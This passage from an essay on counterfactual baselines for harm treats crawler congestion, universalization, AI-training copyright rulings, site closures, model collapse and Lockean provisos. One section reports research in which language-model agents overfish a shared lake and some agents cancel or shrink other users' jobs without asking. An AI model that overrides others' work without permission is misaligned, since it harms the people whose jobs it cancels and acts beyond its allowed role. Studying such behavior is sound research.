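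The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging what each user adds over all possible orders of arrival, as it did for C and D. Suppose a server has spare capacity for 36 requests per second beyond what its readers need. Crawlers X, Y and Z send 12, 24 and 30 requests per second, 66 in all, so the server has to turn away 30 requests per second, starting with the readers' requests. None of the crawlers would do damage alone. Removing X would save 12 of the readers' requests per second, removing Y would save 24 and removing Z would save all 30. These savings again add up to 66, although only 30 requests per second are turned away.

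| Order of arrival | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| X, Z, Y | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Y, Z, X | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Z, X, Y | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 11 | 14 |

Every row adds up to 30, so the averages do too. In general, if v(S) is the loss that a group S would cause by itself and there are n users, the share of user i is

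the sum, over every group S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where |S| is the number of users in S. On the slow server, where all the crawlers are alike, each gets an equal share of the delay, about 0.17 thousandths of a second.

The calculation depends on who counts as a user. It puts the readers first in every order, so they never bear any of the blame. If we counted them as a fourth user, they would bear some of the blame for the loss, because in some orders they would arrive at a server that was already full. Putting the readers first is a choice of baseline, as is measuring a new congestion control algorithm by its effect on the old one.

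The Shapley value is also a poor guide to what one should do. Kagan shows this for simple equal shares, using a case based on one of Parfit's. Five people save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. If each counts as saving five, then any of the five should stay rather than leave to save someone else who would otherwise die. But if one of them left, 26 people would live instead of 25. Since the five are interchangeable, the Shapley value also credits each with five lives and leads to the same mistake. It can be used to divide a bill between X, Y and Z, but an operator deciding whether to switch off X needs to know that this would save 12 requests per second, not 5.

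### What if everyone did this?

Another way to judge a crawler that makes no difference on its own is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to send one. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) suggest that people judge actions this way, rather than by asking what would happen if everyone actually did them. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but nobody thinks it wrong to be one. It is harmless for everyone to feel free to become a dentist, because most people don't want to.

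They tested this with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook lets each user catch many more fish. If one or two people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested. In another, all 19 would like to use it but hold back because they are worried about the fish. John's use of the hook is equally harmless in both versions, but 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44 per cent in the second.

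Participants might simply have thought that John was breaking a local norm, so in a further test the others always held back out of loyalty to traditional fishing. When the hook could not endanger the fish however many people used it, 93 per cent thought it acceptable for John to use it, compared with 51 per cent when widespread use could endanger them. But not everyone reasoned this way. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of people interested in using the hook, 55 per cent of participants always approved of John's choice and 18 per cent never did. Only the remaining 27 per cent changed their answer, mostly around the number at which the fish would begin to suffer.

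This baseline is unusual because it compares two hypothetical lakes, one where nobody uses the hook and one where everybody who wants to use it does. John's act can therefore be wrong even though it leaves nobody worse off, and whether it is wrong depends on the wishes of people who never use the hook. The comparison is better suited to testing a permission than to measuring a loss. If C's owner claims a right to crawl, the site's owner can fairly ask whether the site could extend the same right to everyone who wants it. If it couldn't, C's owner needs a reason for having the right that the others lack.

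Parfit warned in his 1988 draft that it can be disastrous to ignore what others will actually do. If the other 19 holidaymakers have already switched to the new hook and the fish are certain to die out, John will not save any by going without it.

### Language models at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents run by language models share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses. Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely.

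When every agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake has no buffer against extra fishing. If one agent takes 12 tons while the others still take 10, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 96, 88, 72 and then 40, and in the fifth month there isn't enough for everyone's usual catch. The two extra tons don't reduce the others' catch in the first month, so an observer who measured the harm then would miss it.

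The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and many of the other models used it up in the first month or two. The researchers also took a group of four GPT-4o agents that had been cooperating and added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit. With the newcomer, the success rate was 33 per cent and the average catch was about half as large.

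Piatti and colleagues also asked the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and the resource lasted significantly longer. However, the prompt quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives each agent the sustainable amount and states that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more. The improvement may therefore come as much from doing the arithmetic for the agents as from moral reasoning.

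Those models are now old, and newer ones have different problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to serve several people who share a resource. It compared giving each person their own agent with having a single agent serve everyone. In one set of tests, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a token budget too small for all the jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million.

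With a single agent running Opus 5, the researchers got 64 per cent of the value of the best possible plan. With an agent each, they got 30 per cent if the agents could exchange messages and 7 per cent if they couldn't. Greed explains only part of this drop, since the agents also spent tokens on jobs they never finished, and many did nothing at all. In groups of four, 66 per cent of agents running Claude Sonnet 5 took some action on the jobs, but in groups of sixteen only 10 per cent did.

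Some agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall. But a researcher whose job another agent cancelled is worse off than if that agent had been absent, so the cancellation is a harm under the absence baseline even when the group gains from it.

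Comparing separate agents with a single one measures how much the group loses by using separate agents, but doesn't show which agent caused the loss. Not everyone necessarily loses, because the single agent may have dropped someone's unimportant job to make room for the rest. The single agent's result also isn't the best possible. In tests with a fully booked clinic, clearer instructions to the patients' agents raised the success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

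In tests with group orders and bookings, the problem was often timing. Someone might ask for only a side dish so that the others could spend more. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't received it by the time it paid. When the researchers blocked payment until that agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without the change.

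Groups can also do badly because their members are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents choose between two resources, and they complete all eight jobs only if at least six choose the first and at least two choose the second. Giving each agent in a group a different random number hardly changed how many chose the first resource overall. But choices within groups varied more, and nine of the 24 groups completed all their jobs. Asking "what if everyone did this?" is little help here, because the group fails whichever resource everyone chooses.

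### Crawlers in court and at Wikipedia

Bidder's Edge gathered listings from many auction sites so that shoppers could compare them. Its crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, which by eBay's figures was at most about 1.5 per cent of the requests it received. eBay sued for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered the company to stop crawling eBay's site. The judge reasoned partly that if Bidder's Edge could crawl the site, other companies would do the same, and together they might slow the system or make it unavailable.

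The judge's reasoning resembles the kind that Levine and colleagues studied, but it also involved a prediction. eBay had reason to expect more crawlers if the court allowed the first one, whereas John knew that nobody else would use the hook.

The California Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former employee, had sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff over nearly two years. The emails took up employees' time but didn't damage the company's computers or slow them down. The court held, by four votes to three, that this wasn't trespass to chattels, because the tort requires injury to the property itself, such as impaired functioning. It distinguished the crawler cases on the ground that their traffic burdened the system or threatened to.

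Many companies now do what the eBay judge feared others would do. According to slides in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* (July 2025), bandwidth use at the Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had risen by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of bots. In April, The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, republished a post in which the Foundation attributed 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic to bots, but only about 35 per cent of page views. On those figures, a bot's page view caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

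The difference comes from what they read. People tend to look at popular pages, and the Foundation keeps copies of those in data centres around the world. Crawlers work through everything, including rarely visited pages that only the main data centres can supply. Requests from crawlers therefore cost more even if they arrive no faster. (Whether the companies may copy the material at all is a separate question, which involves copyright.)

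Readers rarely notice the added load, because the Foundation keeps spare capacity for sudden surges of interest. But the post warned that constant crawling leaves less room for such surges. After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of one of his debates that some of the Foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour and pages loaded slowly. Budolfson's point about buffers is therefore weaker for crawlers. A buffer makes it unlikely that any one visit will cause trouble, but thousands of crawlers can use up the buffer, and each new one is then more likely to cause trouble.

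The *Hamidi* test still makes it hard to hold any single crawler responsible. The owner of the slow server could prove that 5,900 crawlers together delay readers by nearly a second per page, but if she sued one, she could attribute only a hundredth of a second to it.

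## Shared data, which copying does not use up

A crawler uses a server's time and also copies its pages, but the site keeps the originals. Because data is nonrival, the comparison that worked for bandwidth gives an odd result here. Removing C from the link gives A back 30 Mbps, but removing C's copy of A's files leaves A with the same files as before. Any loss to A must come from what happens after the copying, usually a change in other people's behavior.

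### How copying can cause a loss

Suppose A sells a guide to garden pests for $20, and C copies it and then gives the text away. A loses the extra sales it would have made if C hadn't passed the text on. If 5,000 people download it and 200 of them would otherwise have bought the guide, A loses $4,000. Multiplying all the downloads by the price would give $100,000, which is too high because most of those people would have gone without the guide.

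C might instead use the guide to train a program that writes other gardening guides, none of which contains A's sentences. If readers buy those rather than A's, A loses sales. Here we have to compare A's sales with what they would have been if the program had never learned from A's guide, which is much harder to estimate.

A third kind of loss involves secrecy. Suppose A is a plant nursery that has never published its list of treatments, and earns more because its rivals don't know what works. C's copy leaves the list intact but ends A's advantage, because exclusive knowledge is rival even though the knowledge itself is not. The baseline is how long the secret would have lasted without C's copying. If another nursery was a few months from working out the same treatments, A lost only those months of advantage.

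Copying can also harm people who never owned the data. Suppose B collects web pages for research. If C's program fills the web with unreliable advice, B gets a worse mixture of pages than B would have found without the program. If site owners respond to C's copying by locking their pages, B loses access to them. C took nothing from B in either case. When the owners lock their pages, the decision is theirs, so we also need to know whether they would have done it anyway because of somebody else.

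### The found medicine

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, discusses cases in which someone controls the whole supply of something without taking it from anyone. A researcher makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. This doesn't make others worse off, since they can still get the chemicals. In a harder case, someone finds a natural substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease and takes all of it. Everyone else goes without the medicine, but they would have gone without it anyway, because nobody else would have found the substance.

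Nozick adds that this becomes less certain over time, because the chance grows that someone else would have found the substance. He suggests that the finder's right might weaken as a result, for example through limits on leaving the substance to heirs.

He gives no numbers, but a simple model shows the effect. If other people would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding the substance each year, the chance that they would have found it within *t* years is

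1 − 0.9^t.

That is 10 per cent after one year, 41 per cent after five, 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. If the medicine is worth $1,000 a year to a patient, a finder who refuses to supply it costs that patient an expected $100 a year after one year and about $650 a year after ten. The finder's conduct has not changed, but the absence baseline has risen. On the link, by contrast, A would have 45 Mbps without C at any time of day, as long as B's use and the capacity stay the same.

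The calculation assumes that the next finder would have shared the medicine. If the next finder would also have kept it all, the patient would still have had nothing, and the first finder has the same excuse C had when D was waiting in the queue.

Nozick applies the same reasoning to patents. People who can't use an invention lose nothing if it wouldn't exist without its inventor. But a patent does deprive anyone who later invents the same thing independently, so he thinks they should be free to use and sell their invention, though they may have to prove that they didn't copy it. Proof is difficult because people rarely try to reinvent something they know exists. He therefore suggests a time limit on patents, roughly matching how long independent discovery would have taken.

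A single time limit for all inventions can only be very rough. If the chance that someone else makes the same invention is 10 per cent each year, the average wait for a second inventor is ten years. At 50 per cent the wait is two years, and at 1 per cent it is a hundred. A twenty-year patent would be far too long at 50 per cent and far too short at 1 per cent. No one can check the estimated wait afterwards, because publishing the invention ends the search that would have shown when others would have succeeded.

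The baseline for data can also fall. Suppose C copies public web pages that later go offline for reasons unrelated to C. Latecomers couldn't have got the pages without C either, so C does them no harm by keeping its copy private. But if the owners took the pages down because of C's copying, latecomers would have had them without C, and C has left them worse off. Latecomers who find the pages gone may not be able to tell which happened.

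### Market harm in American copyright law

American courts have had to make such comparisons when applying fair use, a defence that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. Under the fourth factor, courts consider both the harm done by this copier and the harm that would follow if such copying became unrestricted and widespread. Considering the second harm resembles asking "what if everyone did this?", although courts do so to estimate damage to a market rather than to test whether someone acted badly.

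Two judges in the Northern District of California applied the fair use factors to AI training in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup considered a claim by three authors whose books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered a claim by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. Both judges thought training was highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from their original one. Both ruled that the training before them was fair use, but they disagreed about which losses count.

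The simplest theory of harm is direct substitution, in which people read the model's output instead of buying the book, and it failed in both *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. In *Kadrey*, neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Mondaq's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* quotes Judge Alsup's finding in *Bartz* that training "did not and will not displace demand for copies" of the books.

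Both companies had downloaded books from pirate sites, so another possible baseline is the sales the authors would have made if the companies had bought the books. Judge Chhabria thought that the loss of isolated sales to AI developers couldn't outweigh such a transformative use. Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use and ruled that it wasn't fair.

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and that the settlement received approval in July 2026. The settlement comes to about $3,000 per book, far more than the price of a copy. American law lets owners of registered copyrights claim fixed damages of at least $750 per work, and much more for wilful copying, without proving any loss, so the settlement is a poor measure of what the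 authors would otherwise have earned.

### A fee is lost only if somebody owed it

The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* relied mainly on lost licence fees. They argued that AI companies would pay for permission to train on books, and that Meta had deprived them of this income by copying their books without permission. They had some evidence, since Meta had negotiated with publishers and discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before giving up.

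Judge Chhabria held that it didn't matter whether a market for training licences existed. Copyright owners in every fair-use case could say that they had lost the fee for the disputed use, so if that loss counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner every time. The copier owes the fee only if the use isn't fair, which is what the court has to decide. Judge Alsup likewise held that the law didn't entitle authors to such a market.

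The dispute is over the default action. If Meta's default is not to use the book, the author would have received no fee and so has lost nothing, but if the default is to use it and pay, the author has lost the whole fee. As with the golf-shop clerk, the default depends on what is owed. Meta's negotiations help estimate how large the fee would have been, but they can't show that Meta had to pay one.

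The US Copyright Office was more sympathetic to owners in *Generative AI Training*, a report released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It thought lost fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, but not where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable. This makes the argument less circular, because one can observe whether similar users pay for similar material. Some circularity remains, since companies may be paying only because they fear a court will rule against them. Judge Chhabria expected licensing markets to grow if courts required permission, so a market may partly result from the ruling it is supposed to support.

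### Competing with a program that read your book

The third theory, market dilution, concerns new works that compete with the originals without copying them. Judge Chhabria thought plaintiffs would often win with it. A model can write books in a tiny fraction of the time people need, and those books may crowd out human ones. He expected the effect to vary by author and type of book. People would still buy Agatha Christie's novels, but generated books might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Gardening books were more at risk than memoirs that people buy because of who wrote them.

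He also specified that the baseline should be a world in which language models exist but haven't trained on copyrighted books, not a world without language models. Suppose A's gardening guide would sell as follows.

| What the writing programs learned from | Copies of A's guide sold per year |
|---|---|
| No such programs exist | 1,000 |
| Only books that are out of copyright | 900 |
| Every gardening guide except A's | 610 |
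| Every gardening guide, including A's | 600 |

A has lost 400 sales to the programs. On Judge Chhabria's baseline, 300 of those count, because A would have lost the other 100 to programs that copied nothing protected. But if the baseline leaves out only A's guide, the loss is 10 sales, because the programs had thousands of other guides to learn from. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the other case, Judge Alsup reasoned that Anthropic didn't need any particular book.

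The crawlers on the slow server raised the same problem. The fourth factor's reference to widespread conduct supports counting the copied works together. Judge Chhabria was not entirely consistent about this, because he also faulted the authors for not comparing a world where developers can copy *their* books with one where they can't. Read literally, that comparison covers only the thirteen authors' books, and the difference between the two worlds might be close to zero.

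The authors offered hardly any evidence on dilution. They had not mentioned it in their complaint, and they didn't show that Llama could write competing books or that such books took sales from theirs. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. His before-and-after comparison covered a short period, so it couldn't rule out later harm, but the authors had no evidence to rebut it and lost. Judge Chhabria stressed that his ruling didn't make Meta's training lawful in general.

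Judge Alsup had rejected the theory. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to competing works. Judge Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren doesn't enable a single person to produce countless books with little effort. His reply shows that the loss may be large, but Judge Alsup's point was that copyright law doesn't protect authors from this kind of loss.

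Nozick takes a similar view of competition. His condition on taking unowned things doesn't apply when someone "worsens" a seller's position by gathering materials, making the same product and competing with him. But the competitor in Nozick's example uses materials that nobody owned. Judge Chhabria thought that Llama's competition was not "legitimate" in the relevant sense because the model drew on the authors' own expression. That answers Judge Alsup's objection only if authors have a right to stop others from learning from their expression in this way, so the dilution theory also depends partly on what authors are owed.

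In an earlier report, the Copyright Office took the same position on dilution as Judge Chhabria. It acknowledged that the question was new, but thought the statute's wording covered any effect on a work's market.

### The position in late 2026

In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that ROSS, a start-up, had not made fair use of headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, ROSS's contractors used the headnotes to write questions for training a search engine. The court found market harm because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw in the same market.

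The court also pointed out that ROSS could have written its questions from ten million freely available judgments, and used headnotes only because it was easier. This weakens ROSS's excuse for copying, but it also makes the harm smaller on a strict counterfactual comparison. If ROSS would have built the same search engine without the headnotes, the copying harmed Westlaw only by bringing the same competitor to market a little sooner.

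Whether lost licence fees count as harm remains disputed. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed harm to a potential market for licensing AI training data as well as harm from direct competition, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The trial judge had accepted in 2025 that an effect on that potential market was enough. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a commentary on that decision, criticizes the judge for treating the fourth factor as supreme but accepts that his finding on it may have been reasonable because ROSS meant to compete. Mills reads the appeal ruling as a rejection of fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad, since the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*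 (2026) notes, ROSS's product didn't generate new text.

Dilution is now at issue in a large group of New York cases that authors, publishers and newspapers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Outside groups have filed 56 briefs, and at least 44 of them discuss dilution, according to a count that Kang (2026) cites in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The Association of American Publishers warns that its members could lose both revenue and visibility. The Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, calls dilution "ordinary competition", and the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) takes the same side. So far, the two sides have argued mostly about whether such losses count, and much less about how large they are.

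### When owners close their sites

Copyright cases concern the people whose work a company copied. The effect on other web users is harder to bring to court, but *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured part of it. The study examined about 14,000 web domains that supply text for three public training collections, checking each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers are asked not to access.

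In the year to April 2024, new robots.txt restrictions put about 5 per cent of the text in C4, one of the collections, completely off limits. For the most important and actively maintained sites in C4, the figure was at least 28 per cent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

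The 2024 figures compare the web with its state a year earlier, so they use the temporal baseline. They show how much site owners closed, but not how much they would have closed without AI training. Restrictions rose sharply after OpenAI announced its crawler in August 2023, and owners singled out that crawler more than any other, which suggests that training was a major cause. But the study can't determine how much of the closure each company caused, because owners might have imposed many of the same restrictions in response to other crawlers if OpenAI's hadn't existed.

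We also can't tell from a restriction who actually lost access. Kang reports that the court in the OpenAI litigation dismissed a publisher's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully got around robots.txt files, finding that the files are "merely requests". A university researcher who respects such a request loses access to pages that a company can still get by ignoring it. Longpre and colleagues warn that the restrictions affect academic and non-commercial users too. Compared with a web on which nobody had trained AI, those users may have lost more than the companies that prompted the restrictions.

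### Training on machine-made text

The pages that remain open increasingly include AI-written text. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. Each generation tended to lose rare material and become worse at predicting real text. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor.

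Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that machine-made text joins the human text on the web rather than replacing it. They compared the two situations in experiments and in a simple statistical model that estimates a straight-line relationship from noisy data. Let E be the average squared error after training on one batch of human data. After *n* generations,

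- if each new batch replaces the last, the error is E × n;
- if the batches accumulate, the error is at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds about 1.64 E.

The second sum stays small because the *n*th batch is only one *n*th of the accumulated data. Its noise moves the estimate only one *n*th as far as it would if batches replaced each other, so it adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is 10 E if batches replace each other and at most 1.55 E if they accumulate.

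This is good evidence that collapse isn't inevitable, but the baseline is the first model, which had only one batch of data. If people had written all ten batches, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of E, so the error of the model trained on the accumulated mixture could be about fifteen times as large. The right comparison depends on how much people would have written without the machines. The loss is at most about half of E if they would have written nothing more, but much larger if machine-made text replaced human writing that would otherwise have appeared.

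Neither experiment can show how much worse today's web is for training than it would have been without AI, because nobody can collect text from a web without AI to compare. Copies of the web saved before 2022 contain little machine-made text, but they don't cover later events. Companies that saved such copies still have them, while a newcomer may find that many of the same pages have since changed, closed or disappeared.

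## Locke and Nozick on leaving others no worse off

Companies that copied the web early now have text that newcomers can't get. Philosophers have long argued about a similar advantage held by the first people to fence off unowned land. A common condition, known as the Lockean proviso, is that taking an unowned thing must not leave others worse off. To apply it, we need a baseline to compare their situation with.

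### Enough, and as good

In *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke starts from the belief that God gave the earth to everyone in common. He argues that people come to own parts of it by working on them, for example by gathering acorns, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". He compares this to drinking from a river. However much one man drinks, he does not injure another who still has a whole river to drink from.

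When A and B want only 15 Mbps each, the shared link is like the river, because C can take 60 Mbps without slowing them. Locke's separate rule against waste lets people take only what they can use before it spoils. Under it, anyone who lets fruit rot has taken his neighbour's share. An unused processor-hour spoils immediately, so the research group that kept 100 booked hours as a precaution would have broken this rule even if plenty of processors had been left.

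Locke's proviso applies to things that nobody owns yet, and he treats a common held by agreement differently. Nobody could enclose part of an English common without the other commoners' consent, partly because what remained would not be as good for them as the whole had been. Most clusters and links are more like an English common than like Locke's acorns, since somebody owns them and the users have agreed to terms.

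Nozick describes an argument that nobody can meet Locke's condition once there isn't enough of something for everyone. Suppose a company abandons ten servers and eleven people each want to own one. The tenth person to claim a server leaves the eleventh without one, so Locke's condition forbids the tenth claim. But then the ninth person has taken the last server that anyone could rightfully claim. That leaves the tenth person worse off, so the ninth claim is forbidden too. The same reasoning rules out every claim back to the first.

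New knowledge can also change what counts as "enough and as good." Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, imagines a geologist who finds oil under some farms. As far as anyone knew, the farmers may have left equally good land for others, but their own land is now much more valuable than what they left. Varden argues that the proviso would then seem to require redistribution, so owners' rights would depend on what the geologist chose to study.

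### Nozick's weaker condition

Nozick avoids the argument about the servers by counting fewer losses. When someone takes a thing, other people may lose both the chance to own it and the free use of it. His proviso counts only the loss of use. The eleventh person therefore has no complaint about being unable to own a server, provided they can still run their jobs as well as before. More crowding on the servers left in common can count as a loss, but competition from the new owner's products can't.

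Someone whose taking of a resource would otherwise break the proviso may still take it if they compensate the others so that nobody ends up worse off. Varden reads Nozick as saying that a market economy provides this compensation, because people who find no land left can still buy what the landowners produce.

The proviso also limits what owners may do after they acquire something. In Nozick's best-known example, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like for the water. Nor may someone who owned one water hole among many charge whatever they like after all the others dry up, even though the drought isn't their fault. If the proviso forbids taking every hole, it also forbids buying them all up. Nozick adds in a note that the case would differ if the owner's hole had survived because of special precautions. He doesn't explain why, but one reason might be that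 without the owner, that hole would have dried up too.

Nozick expects such cases to be very rare. He calls the baseline "so low" compared with what a society with private property can produce that the question would arise only in a catastrophe or a situation like a desert island. Yet he also says that setting the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he never developed the theory further or answered its critics.

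### A data centre that nobody owns

Suppose a company dissolves and leaves behind an unowned data centre that runs on its own solar panels. A and B use it freely, but nobody repairs the machines. C then takes sole control, makes the repairs and rents time on the machines to A and B. After paying the rent, A earns $3,000 a month. Whether that leaves A worse off depends on which alternative we compare it with.

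| What might have happened instead | A's monthly income | Effect of C's takeover on A |
|---|---|---|
| No private property anywhere | $300 | $2,700 better off |
| C never existed, and nobody took the centre | $3,400 | $400 worse off |
| C left the centre unowned but used it too | $2,900 | $100 better off |
| A, B and C owned it jointly | $3,200 | $200 worse off |
| B took it and charged a lower rent | $3,500 | $500 worse off |

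### A world without property

*The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* argues that Nozick meant the first comparison, with a world in which nobody owns anything. The philosopher David Schmidtz defends private property on similar grounds. He points out that people today live decades longer than the first settlers at Jamestown, so latecomers have gained far more from property than the first arrivals did. Nozick's wording is ambiguous because he states the proviso as a test of a particular taking but then asks whether a whole system of property makes people worse off. His long list of the system's benefits and his choice of examples in which people would otherwise die suggest he had the whole system in mind.

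By this standard, C could raise A's rent by almost $2,700 a month without violating the proviso. The $300 figure is also very hard to estimate. A world without property would have changed over time, so we can't infer its standard of living from the distant past. Its history would have been so different that A would probably never have been born, in which case we would have to compare A with some similar person.

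The baseline is harder for owners to meet when someone gets none of the benefits of property. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* gives the example of Kiribati, a country of low islands that the rising sea may cover. Islanders who have to leave have already gained from property elsewhere in the economy, so the proviso might require little more than helping them settle in another country. The islands' reed warblers have gained nothing from property, so if animals have rights, any serious loss puts the warblers below the baseline. Everyone whose property contributed to the loss then owns that property unjustly unless someone makes up for the loss.

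It doesn't matter who makes up the loss. In another of the article's examples, Smith's and Jones's holdings together leave Adams worse off than he would be without any property, and £10,000 would compensate him. Both holdings become legitimate if Smith or a stranger pays the full amount, and neither is legitimate if nobody pays. This is a sensible way to protect Adams, but it makes Jones's right to keep his holding depend on what other people do.

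Attas (2003), in *The Negative Principle of Just Appropriation*, objects to any appeal to the benefits of the whole system. The proviso is supposed to justify particular takings, so each taking must bring gains that make up for the freedom it removes. Other people's ownership of farms and chip factories benefits A, but that doesn't explain why C should own the data centre.

Spafford's *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* (2023) supports this objection with two examples. In the first, a nurse leaves a small metal sphere in a patient's chest during an operation that saves the patient's life. The patient is better off alive with the sphere than dead without the operation, but that doesn't justify leaving it there. In the second, a rude guest pushes cake into a child's face at her birthday party. The child would still rather have had the party than not, but that doesn't excuse the guest.

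In both examples, the mistaken baseline removes a whole set of actions that was good for the person on balance, when only one of them needs justifying. The right baselines are the operation without the sphere and the party without the cake in the face. Spafford concludes that Nozick makes the same mistake, because his baseline removes every act of appropriation at once.

A defender of Nozick could answer that C's takeover is more like the surgeon's incision, which hurts the patient but is necessary to the operation. That seems wrong, because A would have nearly all the benefits of property without this takeover. But the same is true of almost any single taking, just as no single pint in Parfit's desert noticeably relieved anyone's thirst. The benefits of the system may therefore justify a general practice of letting people own things, even though each taking contributes little. They still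 don't justify a taking that contributes nothing, or the rent that C charges.

### If the taker had never existed

Spafford instead compares C's takeover with the closest possible world in which C never existed, which applies the absence baseline to ownership. David Gauthier uses a similar comparison in his revision of the proviso. Spafford asks how people would fare in each world if everyone respected the rights they had there, so C can't satisfy the proviso merely because A ignores C's claim and uses the machines anyway.

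Spafford chooses this baseline mainly because he thinks a moral theory should not let people leave others worse off when they are responsible for doing so. In his example, B pours a bucket of sand into H's house while O watches and doesn't help clean it up. H would have been better off if either had chosen differently, but only B is responsible for the mess. The sand would still be there if O were removed from the world, but not if B were.

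Comparing with a world where the agent never existed avoids the omission problem. If Batman had never existed, Robin would have had no golf clubs from him, so Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping them. For the same reason, Spafford thinks people can own their bodies. If you refuse to give a kidney to someone who needs one, you leave them no worse off, since your kidney wouldn't exist without you. But if you stand in the only doorway to someone's office and claim a right not to be moved, you leave them worse off than if you had never existed. Spafford therefore accepts only a limited self-ownership, which doesn't include a right against being pushed aside in that case.

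However, the comparison can excuse too much. Suppose the wind blows sand into H's house and B cleans it up, but a few days later B pours in a bucketful. If B had never existed, the windblown sand would still be there, so H seems no worse off because of B. Spafford would remove B but keep the good and bad effects of B's earlier actions. On a cluster, this would stop C from using last month's loan of processor-hours to excuse ruining A's call today.

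Spafford also admits that the comparison fails if somebody else would have poured in just as much sand. He argues that this can't happen with ownership, because a rival's attempt to appropriate the thing would break the proviso too. If C had no right to take the data centre, neither did D, and in a world where everyone respects rights it would have stayed open to all. This argument works for ownership but not for use, because D, who was waiting to transfer data, could have left A with 15 Mbps without owning the link.

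### If the taker had left it alone

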